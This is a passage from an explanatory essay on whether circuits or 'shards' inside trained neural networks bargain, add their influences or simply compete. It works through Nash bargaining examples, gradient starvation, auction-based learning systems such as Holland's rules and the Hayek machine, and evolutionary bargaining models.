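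When Kunda and colleagues replaced the weight changes with steering vectors at a single layer, they got the intended behaviours at most 46% of the time. They attribute the error to curvature, meaning the effect of a small extra push changes as the total push grows. Acting on one layer instead of all of them probably also accounts for some of the error.

Addition is a good approximation for moderate pushes in directions that overlap little, but a poor one for strong or numerous pushes. Researchers chose these vectors and added them from outside, so the influences of a network's own circuits may add less neatly. Still, saturation, rescaling and overlap explain much of addition's failure in these experiments without any bargaining.

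### Three options, two values

Even when people know exactly what an agent chose and how much each option was worth, they may not be able to tell whether it bargained or added. Suppose two values, A and B, score three options:

| Option | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| z | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A sum that weights the two values equally is highest for x. Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the gains over the fallbacks, is y if both fallbacks are zero. Since y is not the best option under either value, an agent that chose it would seem to have compromised.

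But a network can also reach y by adding, if each circuit contributes the logarithm of its score. The totals are then 1.79 for x, 2.20 for y and 1.61 for z. Softmax exponentiates these totals, which gives the products of the original scores, so the agent picks x 30% of the time, y 45% and z 25%. With raw scores, the figures would be 58%, 21% and 21%. Logarithms favour the middle option because they penalise low scores heavily, and a rule can do that without the circuits exchanging offers.

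Perhaps a sum of raw scores could also pick y if one value counted for more than the other. Let *w* be the weight on A's scores and 1 − *w* the weight on B's. The totals are:

x: 6*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 5*w*

y: 3*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3

z: *w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 4*w*

For y to beat x, *w* must be below 0.4. For y to beat z, it must be above 0.5. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum of the raw scores picks y. On a graph with A's scores along the bottom and B's up the side, y lies just below the straight line from x to z, so x or z has a higher sum whatever the weight.

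This happens even though y is what economists call efficient, meaning that no other option on the list is better for both values. Any option that maximises a sum with positive weights is efficient, but y shows that an option can be efficient without maximising any such sum.

Allowing lotteries closes this gap. A lottery that gives x with 45% probability and z otherwise is worth 3.25 to A and 3.2 to B on average, which is better for both than y. Once every such mixture is available, y is no longer efficient, and every outcome that is still efficient maximises some weighted sum.

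Nash's own theory allows lotteries, so his actual solution here is a lottery with a 52.5% chance of x and a 47.5% chance of z, rather than y. It is worth 3.625 to A and 2.9 to B. A weighted sum is compatible with this answer if A's weight is 4/9 and B's is 5/9, because x, z and all mixtures of the two then tie for first place. The sum therefore allows Nash's lottery without singling it out. These weights are inversely proportional to the two gains, as they are at Nash's solution in general. Someone who fitted weights to a bargain after the fact would therefore find some that worked, and might conclude that the agent had been adding.

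(The random draw in a softmax is not a lottery of this kind. It gives y some probability too, and two bargainers who could agree on any lottery would give it none.)

Changing a fallback can change which option the bargain selects, but not which option the sum selects. In the three-option example without lotteries, if A's fallback is now 2 and B's is still 0, A would refuse z, which is worth only 1 to A. A gains 4 from x and 1 from y, so the products of A's and B's gains are 4 × 1 = 4 for x and 1 × 3 = 3 for y. The bargain therefore moves from y to x. With lotteries, the chance of x rises from 52.5% to 72.5%.

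A fixed sum makes the same choice after the fallback changes. Measuring A's scores from 2 instead of 0 subtracts 2 from every total and leaves their order unchanged, so the equal sum still picks x. The fixed sum of logarithms doesn't depend on the fallback, so it still picks y. The bargain agrees with the sum of logarithms before the change and with the equal sum after it, so someone who saw only one of the bargain's choices would find a fixed sum that matched it.

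Some of the rules also respond differently to rescaling. If B's scores are all tripled, the equal sum switches from x to z, because a sum of raw scores gives more weight to whichever circuit produces bigger numbers. Nash's solution and the sum of logarithms both stay at y, because tripling every product doesn't change which one is largest. Nash designed his solution so that the size of the units wouldn't matter.

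### Experiments that could tell them apart

Researchers could test for these differences in real networks if they can first find the circuits for A and B and measure what each contributes to the decision.

Researchers could test for bargaining by changing what happens when an agent fails to choose. Suppose an agent in a maze has ten steps to commit to one of three routes, and the game otherwise moves it to a default square. Researchers could put a little cheese on that square. If the agent always commits in time, a fixed sum of what the routes are worth would favour the same route as before. A bargain should shift towards the route with more cheese, because the better default strengthens the cheese value's bargaining position. But seeing more cheese might also cause a shift by making the cheese circuits more active. To control for that, researchers could put the same cheese on a square that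 the agent can see but never reach, and count only the difference between the two cases as evidence of bargaining.

A network that merely computed Nash's product would also respond to the default square, as long as its formula used the cheese there as A's fallback. If the fallback never varied in training, the network might have learned to use a fixed number instead. It would then fail the test, even though all its choices in training matched those of a bargain.

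Researchers could also hide B's state from A. Mini and colleagues overwrote activations with values from other mazes, and the same method could be used on whatever carries information from B's circuit to A's, while leaving B's own influence on the output alone. A's contribution would stay the same in a sum but should change in a bargain, because A's concession depends on what B is doing or is likely to do. Overwriting can disturb a network for other reasons, so as a control, researchers would also need to insert values from situations in which B's state was the same. A change in A's contribution would still not prove that the circuits had bargained, since one circuit can suppress another without any agreement.

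In the network that computes a formula, two circuits send their scores to a common stage, which multiplies the gains. Blocking the path from B to A changes nothing, because A's scores don't depend on B. Keeping B's scores from reaching the common stage could change the action, but not A's scores. Researchers who recorded only the action could mistake a changed action for A withdrawing a concession.

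The most direct experiment removes a concession by B in one context and checks whether A's concession in another disappears. Suppose A favours biscuits and B favours fitness, and they conflict in two rooms. In the kitchen, A's way is worth 5 to A and 1 to B, and B's way is worth 1 to A and 4 to B. In the hall, A's way is worth 4 and 1, and B's way 1 and 5. That gives four possible plans:

| Kitchen | Hall | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum | Product |
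|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's way | A's way | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| A's way | B's way | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| B's way | A's way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| B's way | B's way | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 |

With zero fallbacks, the sum and the bargain both choose A's way in the kitchen and B's way in the hall. If researchers then strengthen B's influence in the kitchen until the agent always goes B's way there, only the last two plans remain. The sum still chooses B's way in the hall, by 11 to 10, but the bargain switches to A's way, by 25 to 18, because B no longer gives way in the kitchen.

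For this to happen, information about the kitchen must affect the decision in the hall. The maze-solver chooses each move from the current picture of the maze, so an intervention in one maze can't affect its choices in the next unless training continues in between. Such a network would fail the test whatever its circuits were like, but an agent that remembers or plans ahead could pass it.

A network that applied the product formula to each room separately would fail, because B's way comes out ahead by 5 to 4 in the hall whatever happens in the kitchen. A network that applied the formula to whole plans would pass. An agent for which each extra biscuit matters less than the one before would also pass, because getting no biscuits in the kitchen would make a biscuit in the hall worth more. With zero fallbacks, maximising Nash's product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the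 payoffs, so it can't be distinguished from this kind of diminishing return.

It would also help to include trials in which B gives way in the kitchen as usual but the biscuit tin is empty, so A gets no more there than if B had insisted on its own way. An agent that simply wants biscuits more after going without should push for A's way in the hall whether the tin was empty or B insisted, and so should one that recalculates the product from what A has received so far. If A's concession was a return for B's restraint, A has more reason to keep to it when the tin was empty, because B did its share. How firmly A should keep to it depends on the terms of the deal, since two people might well agree in advance that an empty tin cancels it.

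A network could get all of this right with a single calculation and no parties. To check, researchers could alter the calculation so that it chose an action that left A worse off than its fallback would. If A were a party, some part of the network that carried A's preferences would have to be able to block that action, whereas a network that only computed a formula would go ahead with the action that scored highest.

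## Competition that involves no bargaining

Parts of a system can interact without bargaining or simply adding their influences. One part may suppress another, slow its learning or outbid it in an auction. Neither part then has the effect it would have had alone, but neither has necessarily made a concession. So a finding that a network's circuits don't simply add is not enough to show that they bargain, because ordinary competition may explain it.

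### Gating, inhibition and normalisation

One circuit gates another when its output multiplies the other's signal. A gate of 1 lets the whole signal through, and a gate of 0 blocks it. A circuit inhibits another when it subtracts from the other's signal. Suppose a biscuit circuit produces a signal of 3, and a fitness circuit subtracts from it before the network sets negative results to zero. Subtracting 2 leaves a signal of 1, while subtracting 3 or 10 leaves nothing. Without the fitness circuit, the biscuit circuit would contribute its full 3, so simply adding the circuits' separate influences doesn't adequately describe a network wired like this.

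Normalisation makes several numbers share a fixed total, as the softmax does with the probabilities of actions. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also use a softmax in their attention step. The network scores each earlier word, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that set how much the network draws on each word. If two words both score 0, each gets half the weight. Raising one score to 3 cuts the other word's weight to about 5%, although its own score is still 0. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) shows that once one word dominates, another word's weight shrinks exponentially with the gap between their scores.

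Circuits can also inhibit each other. Suppose one starts at 5 and another at 4, and each loses half of the other's current value at every layer. After one layer they are at 3 and 1.5, and after two they are at 2.25 and 0. A small initial lead is enough to reduce the other circuit to zero, much as if the weaker side had given in. If the second circuit had started at 2, the first would have been at 4 after one layer, not 3. Weakening one circuit therefore leaves the other stronger, whereas bargainers, such as flatmates with a deal about the thermostat, ease off together.

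One circuit can inhibit another even if none of the five conditions for bargaining is met. Neither circuit needs preferences, a fallback or any expectation about the other, and the suppressed circuit gets nothing in return.

### What a coalition of shards could be

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has asked what competition and coalitions among the shards of shard theory would mean inside a network. His best guess is that shards are loosely connected subnetworks that each produce a particular behaviour, and that they compete by passing through a normalising step such as a softmax. They would then be competing for shares of a fixed total, which requires no bargaining.

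Millidge was less sure how coalitions could arise. He suggested positive feedback, in which the early parts of one shard's circuit also activate another's, and perhaps the reverse. The two would then tend to become active together, and might eventually merge. Suppose two circuits each start at 1, and each gains half of the other's value at every layer. After two layers both have reached 2.25, whereas either one alone would have stayed at 1. (A forward pass runs in one direction only, so feedback like this needs circuits that spread over several layers, or an agent whose earlier outputs return as inputs.)

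Two circuits that strengthen each other are more like a coalition than two whose outputs are only added, because each weakens when the other is switched off. But the connections between them fix how much each gains, even if the resulting action suits neither, and neither circuit can choose whether to take part. A researcher who switched one off and saw the other weaken might mistake this for a partner pulling out of an agreement.

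Millidge also described two kinds of network that would not have shards of this sort. One might first work out what the situation calls for and then do it, so any competition would be between interpretations of the input rather than between actions. The other might be a single circuit so tightly connected that each reward changes the whole network, which slightly changes the probability of every option.

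He found the evidence mixed. In image classifiers, detectors for dogs build on detectors for fur, which build on detectors for curves, and each detector depends on many in the layers before it. That looks more like one big circuit. But in transformers, researchers have isolated fairly independent circuits for narrow tasks, such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence. If the one-big-circuit view is right, there are no separate shards to compete.

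### Competition for credit

Circuits can also compete during training, over thousands of forward passes. Classifiers and language models usually learn by reducing the log loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Because *p* comes from a softmax,

log loss = −(correct logit) + log(sum of exp(logit) over all answers)

If the correct logit rises slightly, the first term falls by the same amount and the second rises by *p* times that amount. The push on the correct logit is therefore 1 − *p*, which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. A circuit that starts to favour the correct answer when *p* is already 0.95 gets a tenth of the push it would have had at 0.5. Policy gradient methods multiply each reward by the same factor, so reward does little to strengthen a new circuit once the rewarded action is nearly certain.

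Suppose two features both point to the correct one of two answers every time, but one has a signal of 2 and the other a signal of 1. Each feature has its own weight, which starts at zero. At every step, each weight grows in proportion to its feature's signal times the shared push, so the strong feature's weight is always twice the weak one's. A feature's contribution to the log-odds is its signal times its weight, so the strong feature contributes four times as much as the weak one.

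When the log-odds reach 3, a probability of 95%, the strong feature supplies 2.4 and the weak one 0.6. On its own, the weak feature's contribution would have kept growing until it reached 3. If the strong feature's signal were 3 instead of 2, the weak one would supply only 0.3. The weak feature is the same in all these cases, and the two never exchange a signal, so they affect each other only through the loss they share.

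*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The gradient determines how training adjusts each weight to reduce the loss. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the term more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks, which are approximately linear in their weights, when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples.

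They also trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in coloured images. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images. The shapes were learnable, since networks that saw only grey images reached 73.0%, close to the maximum of 75% possible with the deliberately noisy labels.

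Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the push disappears. Accuracy rose to 68.4%. The new networks had still learned the colours, since they did just as badly as the old ones on test images with colour but no digit. Changing one term of the loss restored the influence of shape, without anything like a new agreement between circuits.

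The same approach helped classify hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. A version of the penalty raised accuracy from 40% to 83% on the group with the lowest accuracy, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a later proof for a small network that is not approximately linear. The label depends on whether two inputs match, and a third input usually agrees with the label. The third input is a shortcut because it is easier to learn than the real rule.

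At first the shortcut and the real rule grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the shortcut starts out much larger. Once the network is confident in the cases where the shortcut works, the push from training weakens and the real rule almost stops growing. If the shortcut fails rarely enough, the trained network is nearly always right when the shortcut works and nearly always wrong when it doesn't. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the rule without the shortcut present.

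A shortcut that fails more often leaves more mistakes to learn from. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for an idealised network with one neuron, once the shortcut has settled, the real rule grows less than a quarter as fast when the shortcut fails in 1% of cases as when it fails in 10%. In their simulations, the rule could eventually overtake the shortcut. The neurons then divided into one group for the rule and another for the shortcut, which the network never fully unlearned. This division came from the same weight updates, without any exchange between the groups, though someone who saw only the finished network might describe it as a division of territory.

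Attention makes late learning even harder. Zhao and Du show that the gradient on a word's attention score is proportional to the word's current attention weight, so the network learns little from words it gives little attention. They trained a small transformer on simple computer code, where attention settled early on symbols such as "=" and ";". The learning signal for variable names stayed low until attention to the symbols weakened, then rose sharply.

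Their theory also predicts competition between circuits that could do the same job. Transformers run attention through several parallel units, called heads. Once one head has learned to link a variable to its definition, less error remains for the others to learn from, so only a few heads do that job. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes a similar effect in the later training of language models, where common, easy words use up most of the training before the model learns from rare and informative ones.

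The training method also affects which circuits prevail. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that networks make better use of the more reliable features when the learning rate is higher, meaning that each training step changes the weights by more. Engineers can therefore change the outcome by changing this one number before training, when the circuits don't exist yet.

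A bargainer can refuse to cooperate unless it gets something back. A starved circuit has no such option, and the circuit that starves it does so just by working well early on, much as a tall tree shades a seedling. (It would be a different matter if a shard could foresee which situations reinforce its rivals and steer the agent away from them.)

### Bids that cost something

In shard theory, a shard gives up nothing when it bids, but since the 1980s computer scientists have built learning systems in which the winning bidder must give something up.

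Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described a system of many if-then rules that post messages for other rules to respond to. Each rule has a strength, a number that serves both as a record of its usefulness and as its money. A round has four steps:

1. Every rule whose conditions the current messages satisfy makes a bid. The bid is a small fraction of the rule's strength, and the fraction is larger for rules with more specific conditions.
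2. The highest bidders become active and post their own messages.
3. Each winner's strength drops by the amount of its bid, and the rules whose messages triggered it share that amount.
4. In the next round, the winner collects payments from any rules that its own message triggers. If the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment share it.

For example, a rule with a strength of 80 that bids an eighth of its strength drops to 70 when it wins. If two rules triggered it, each receives 5. The winner ends up stronger than it started only if it then receives more than 10. Over many repetitions, reward passes back along the chain to the earlier rules that made it possible. A rule that triggers others without setting up a situation they can use keeps losing strength and gets little back, so it eventually becomes too weak to compete.

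Holland noticed that rules can protect one another under this scheme. Suppose one rule is "if there is a biscuit, eat it" and a more specific rule is "if there is a mouldy biscuit, leave it". When the biscuit is mouldy, the specific rule bids more and wins. The general rule therefore keeps its bid instead of spending it on an action that would have earned little or nothing, and is more likely to survive. This protection is a side effect of deducting only the winner's bid, though it resembles a pact.

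Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that systems like Holland's never built long chains of rules that solved interesting problems. They attribute this to the lack of clear ownership. Because many rules are active at once and share the reward, a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if it makes the system perform worse.

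Their alternative, the Hayek machine, sells the whole world to one agent at a time. The idea goes back to Baum's 1996 *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. Each agent is a short computer program with some wealth. In every auction, each agent simulates its program's effect on the current state of the world and returns a number that serves as an estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts on the world, and keeps any reward as well as whatever the next winner pays. An agent that buys the world for 6 and sells it for 7 has made 1 by improving it. Rich agents produce mutated copies, and agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

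Starting from random programs, this economy learned to copy stacks of 200 coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Other methods at the time could copy stacks of at most 8. When Baum and Durdanovic instead picked each winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks.

These are literal bids, in which an agent offers a price, loses that amount if it wins, and can't offer more than it has. The auction program enforces payment. The current owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If there is no sale, the owner keeps the world. A higher price benefits the owner at the buyer's expense, but both can gain from a sale.

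The Hayek machine therefore comes close to bargaining, although its agents don't haggle. It is doubtful whether they count as parties to a bargain, because a fixed program sets each agent's valuations. An agent that values states badly goes broke instead of revising them.

In Chang, Kaushik and colleagues' *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the bidders are neural networks that can learn. In the simplest version, each controls one action. The highest bidder gets to act but pays only the second-highest bid, and training adjusts its weights according to its own profit:

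profit = reward + *γ* × next round's winning bid − second-highest bid now

Here *γ* is a discount factor. If there is no immediate reward, *γ* is 0.99, the next winning bid is 0.8 and the second-highest current bid is 0.7, the winner's profit is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.092. Losers get zero. Each bidder has a clone that controls the same action, so when all bids match the actions' true values, the two highest bids are equal and the winner pays what it bid.

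When the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders gain nothing by bidding low, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. A bidder that knows what winning is worth to it therefore does best to bid that amount, whatever its rivals bid, and doesn't need to model them. Chang and colleagues proved that if all the others bid the true long-run value of their actions, no bidder gains by doing otherwise, and that the group chooses the best actions when everyone bids this way.

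Unlike Holland's rules and Baum's agents, these bidders have no stock of money. The price is only subtracted from the reward they are trained on, so a bidder that bids too much never goes broke and instead learns to bid less. The bids are still literal, because winning at too high a price lowers the bidder's reward.

| | Opposed interests, but a gain from a deal | Fallback | Expectation about the other side | Conditional concession | Commitment |
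|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Not needed | No | No | No | No |
| Competition for credit | Not needed | No | No | No | No |
| Holland's rules | Only as profit and loss | No | No | Automatic payment | Built in |
| Hayek machine | Yes, over the price | Owner keeps the world | Not needed | Sale for a price | Built in |
| Chang and colleagues' bidders | Yes, over the price | Losing, for a profit of 0 | Not needed | Sale for a price | Built in |

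Ordinary networks don't contain anything quite like a budget. Probabilities must total one, and so must attention weights, which makes both scarce. But a circuit that dominates one softmax can contribute just as much to the next, and the circuits it outweighs get nothing in exchange. Baker's doughnut shard, for instance, can make its 10 bids again whenever there is a doughnut in the room. Some training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, which resembles a tax, but this affects active and idle circuits alike and transfers nothing from one circuit to another.

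Chang and colleagues point to a more basic difference. When a whole network is trained with backpropagation, the usual method of calculating how to change each weight, every weight changes to improve the same objective, and no component has its own. They compare this to a command economy. Payments between circuits would have no purpose there, because no circuit has a separate profit.

A market can, however, run outside the network. In *Economy of Minds*, published in June 2026, agents compete in auctions, pay one another and accumulate wealth. They all use the same language model with fixed weights, but have different prompts. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the researchers tried the system on tasks in areas including mathematics, finance and hardware design. A ledger outside the model records the agents' budgets, so someone who examined only the weights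 would not find the market.

### Stable shares without negotiators

A division that matches Nash's solution can arise without negotiation. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young showed that people with little foresight can reach one through precedent and occasional mistakes.

In the model described in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994), one person from a large population meets one from another in each period, and both claim a share of a fixed sum at the same time. If the claims fit within the sum, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, they get nothing. Each person first looks at a random sample of recent claims from the other side, then makes the claim that would have the best average payoff against them. They don't plan ahead, and they occasionally make mistakes.

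Any division can become a convention. If landlords have always claimed £80 of every £100 and farmers £20, each side does best to continue. Mistakes can end the convention. Suppose people claim in multiples of £10, and an eighth of the farmers in a landlord's sample mistakenly claimed £30. The landlord can then expect a claim of £80 to succeed seven times out of eight, for an average of £70. A claim of £70 would get the same amount every time. With any more mistakes, claiming £70 earns more on average, and farmers who see landlords doing so will start to claim £30.

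The farmers are harder to move. A farmer would have to see more than half the landlords claiming £90 before he gained by lowering his own claim from £20 to £10. The 80–20 convention is therefore much more likely to become 70–30 than 90–10. At 50–50, mistakes have to make up a fifth of the sample to move either side, while a smaller share is enough to upset any other division. If mistakes are rare, the populations spend most of their time at 50–50 over the very long run.

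Young's general result is that the division people observe most often is close to Nash's solution, with an adjustment. The adjustment favours the side that gathers more information, because it takes more mistakes to sway a larger sample. By Agastya's formula, if both sides care only about money and one consults twice as many precedents as the other, that side gets about two-thirds.

The same reasoning works when one side has a better fallback. Suppose whole populations of Anns and Bens divide the £100, and every Ann gets £20 elsewhere if the claims clash. At 60–40, an Ann or a Ben who holds out risks losing £40. Each side gives way once mistakes make up more than a quarter of its sample, and every other division is easier to dislodge. This is the same 60–40 split as Nash's solution. The population would therefore pass the test of changing the fallback to see whether the outcome shifts, although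 no Ann has discussed terms with a Ben.

Being tough in individual encounters can even backfire. In Agastya's version, people can also collect part of any money their claims leave over, and the side that collects more of this remainder gets less in the long run. Its members lose little by claiming less, since they recover much of the difference from the remainder, so fewer mistakes by the other side are enough to make them lower their claims. Nobody in the model anticipates this. Sáez-Martí and Weibull note in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (1999) that a person might gain by predicting the other side's best reply instead of only reacting to past claims.

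A related model in *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) explains why extreme arrangements tend not to last. Each spouse in a couple proposes a rule for owning property, and both get nothing if their proposals differ. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other spouse, and joint ownership is worth 3 to each. Where sole ownership is the norm, the side without property starts proposing joint ownership once more than a quarter of the other side does. Joint ownership is more stable because one side abandons it only when more than three-eighths of the other side offers it sole ownership. Dissatisfied groups change their behaviour sooner, so the outcome depends on how satisfied each side is relative to the other, even though nobody makes that comparison.

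The exact result depends on how people make mistakes. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares several versions of this kind of model. If every mistake is equally likely, the long-run norm is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If people deviate only in their own favour, it is the Nash solution. If they also deviate less often when they would lose more by it, it is the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains. So the solution a population settles on may depend more on how its members make mistakes than on what anyone considers fair.

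The people in Young's models meet some of the conditions for bargaining. They have preferences, they get nothing if their claims are incompatible, and they adjust their claims to what they expect from the other side. But they respond to the other population's past claims, not to anything the person they meet does in return, and none of them aims at the division that eventually prevails.

For training to work like this inside a network, each circuit would need its own payoff, and both circuits would have to lose whenever their demands clashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward to the whole network, and that reward also weakens the circuits that opposed the rewarded action. So two circuits that repeatedly clash in the same situation are more likely to end up with one dominating than with a stable division.

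## Whether parts of a trained network meet the conditions for bargaining

If anything inside a trained network bargains, it is probably a circuit, a group of components that together produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes circuits as graphs that show how components causally interact. Two thermostats in one room also interact causally, but bargaining requires much more. A circuit would need its own preferences and fallback, some expectation about the other side, concessions that depend on what the other side does, and a reason to rely on that side.

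### Circuits as parties

Pope and Turner say that shards are not discrete subagents. They estimate that most shards are optimisers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is. A bacterium that feeds on sugar changes direction less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising. This tends to bring it to food, but it has no plan for getting there and can't compare routes.

Chan, who posts online as LawrenceC, understood subagents as fairly rational agents, whereas shards by default do no planning or search of their own and only carry out strategies learned through reinforcement. A writer whose essays describe the human mind as a collection of subagents replied that some of those subagents are merely habitual too. Chan found it odd to call a habit an agent, since the word implies at least some pursuit of goals, and the writer admitted to having drifted towards "subsystems"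 and "parts" for that reason. A habit can't weigh up an offer, so at most the more sophisticated shards could bargain.

A reader asked Turner whether a very complicated shard, such as one for making money on the stock market, might be an agent after all. Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards won't have private world models, meaning models they could consult in relative isolation from other shards. But Turner admitted to knowing little about how advanced shards would interact.

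Another commenter thought shards might well have separate world models, and cited a theory from neuroscience. On this theory, someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar recalls memories of each, such as how it tasted and how they felt afterwards. These memories are stored in physically separate networks, which must send their evidence one at a time because only a few pathways lead to the neurons that add it up. Each network would then be a small world model that also counts for or against some action, which would make it a shard, or at least an important part of one. These models would be separate in that the memory that juice tastes sweet, for example, contains nothing about when adults expect a child to say "thank you".

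Separate memories would let shards have different information, as real bargainers usually do. But bargainers must also be able to rank possible settlements and reject them, which a record that juice is sweet can't do. Transformers also keep information less separate, because each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream. Whatever one circuit writes there is available to every later layer.

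Experiments on language models give another reason for doubt. Researchers identify a task's circuit partly by checking that the model does worse at the task without it. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), removing one task's circuit harms performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit does. If the same components serve many tasks, they can't easily belong to only one party. Shards might be better separated than these circuits, since a value isn't a task, but that would need evidence. The cheese-tracking channels in the maze-solver look more specialised, but they carry information about where the cheese is, and that information alone isn't a preference for getting it.

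### One loss, several directions

Even clearly separate circuits would have nothing to bargain over if they all favoured the same outcomes. Training arguably makes them do so, because backpropagation, as Chang and colleagues noted, changes every weight to improve the same objective. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) points out that we can recast any neural network as a game by treating its units as players, each trying to reduce its own loss. If each unit's loss is the network's loss, all the players have identical payoffs. They are a team, like Schelling's parachutists, who had to coordinate but had no shares to divide.

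One way to resist this argument is to give the parts different payoffs. *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* (2024) treats whole layers as players with different objectives and proves that a network's long-run outcomes are the Nash equilibria of their game, the states in which no player could do better by changing only its own move. With three or more layers, the game may not have a potential, a single function that could replace all the players' separate objectives.

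However, these objectives are derived from what the layers already do. Take a layer that turns negative results into zero. In this game, its objective is to output the non-negative number closest to the weighted sum it receives, so it outputs 3 when the sum is 3 and 0 when the sum is −2. It always achieves this objective, because the objective restates its rule. We could give a thermostat an objective in the same way, but we would not learn from it whether the thermostat could accept a deal.

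A better reply is that the loss shapes circuits but isn't the goal they steer towards. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* sketches a single reward function that might produce both the doughnut shard and the thinness shard. It gives the agent +1 immediately for eating a doughnut, −10 several steps later, and +0.5 for avoiding a room with a doughnut in it. The immediate reward strengthens whatever led the agent to eat, and the reward for avoidance strengthens something else in a different context.

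Baker's sketch was only a proposal, but the maze-solver shows something similar. Training on a single reward gave it two tendencies, one to head for the cheese and one to head for the corner, which conflict only in mazes unlike those it was trained on. The team argument therefore holds for training but supports few conclusions about situations that training didn't cover.

Two circuits can push in opposite directions, as two thermostats can, without having opposed preferences. To have opposed preferences, each circuit would have to rank several outcomes, including ones it isn't currently pushing for, because a compromise is usually neither side's first choice.

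### What a circuit could fall back on

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, supply a ranking of this kind. They represent each part of a network as a probability distribution over outcomes, and define an outcome's value to a part as the logarithm of the probability that part gives it. Adding the parts' logits then amounts to taking a weighted product of their distributions, which statisticians call logarithmic pooling. They then ask whether the expected value to each part is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

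Suppose A and B both strongly favour x, but A's second choice is y and B's is z. With equal weights, pooling gives:

| Who decides | x | y | z | Average value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| A and B pooled | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |
| B alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.53 |

A does better in the pool than alone, and by symmetry so does B. Pooling makes their shared favourite more likely, and each gains more from that than it loses on its second choice. Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual gains need at least three outcomes. With only two, the pooled probability of each outcome lies between A's and B's, so at least one part always loses. Mutual gains are also impossible if the network averages the parts' probabilities instead of adding their logits. For some sets of parts, no choice of weights lets every part gain from pooling.

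This comes closer to the theory of bargaining than anything else written about networks' parts, since it compares a joint outcome with an alternative. But the alternative, A's own distribution, isn't quite a fallback. If A withdrew from the network in this example, B's distribution would take over, and A would get −0.53 instead of −0.36. In any case, A can't choose either distribution. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a part belongs to a group if it gains from the pooling, whether or not it could have stayed out.

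There is also no obvious equivalent of walking away. A softmax produces an action whatever happens, so the nearest thing to a breakdown is a standoff. Imagine that one circuit favours biscuits and another favours fitness, and that each can add 5 to the logit of a single option. Biscuits are worth 4 to the biscuit circuit, fruit 3 and nothing 0. To the fitness circuit, eating nothing is worth 4, fruit 3 and biscuits 0. If all three logits start at zero, the average values are:

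| Biscuit circuit pushes for | Fitness circuit pushes for | Worth to biscuit circuit | Worth to fitness circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fruit | Nothing | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Biscuits | Fruit | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Fruit | Fruit | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the agent has biscuits about half the time and nothing the other half. Both circuits would do better if both switched to fruit, but each would do worse by switching alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would benefit from a conditional concession, in which each switches only if the other does.

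A network could even use gating to implement a suitable rule, with the biscuit circuit pushing for fruit when the fitness circuit does and for biscuits otherwise. That would be the closest thing to refusing, though the circuit might only be following a rule, as the engineered thermostats might have been. The payoffs in the table are stipulated. In a real network, researchers can measure the pushes but would have to infer the payoffs from how the pushes change.

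### Which circuit can answer which

The rule works only if the biscuit circuit can detect what the fitness circuit is promoting. In a transformer, that depends on where the two circuits are.

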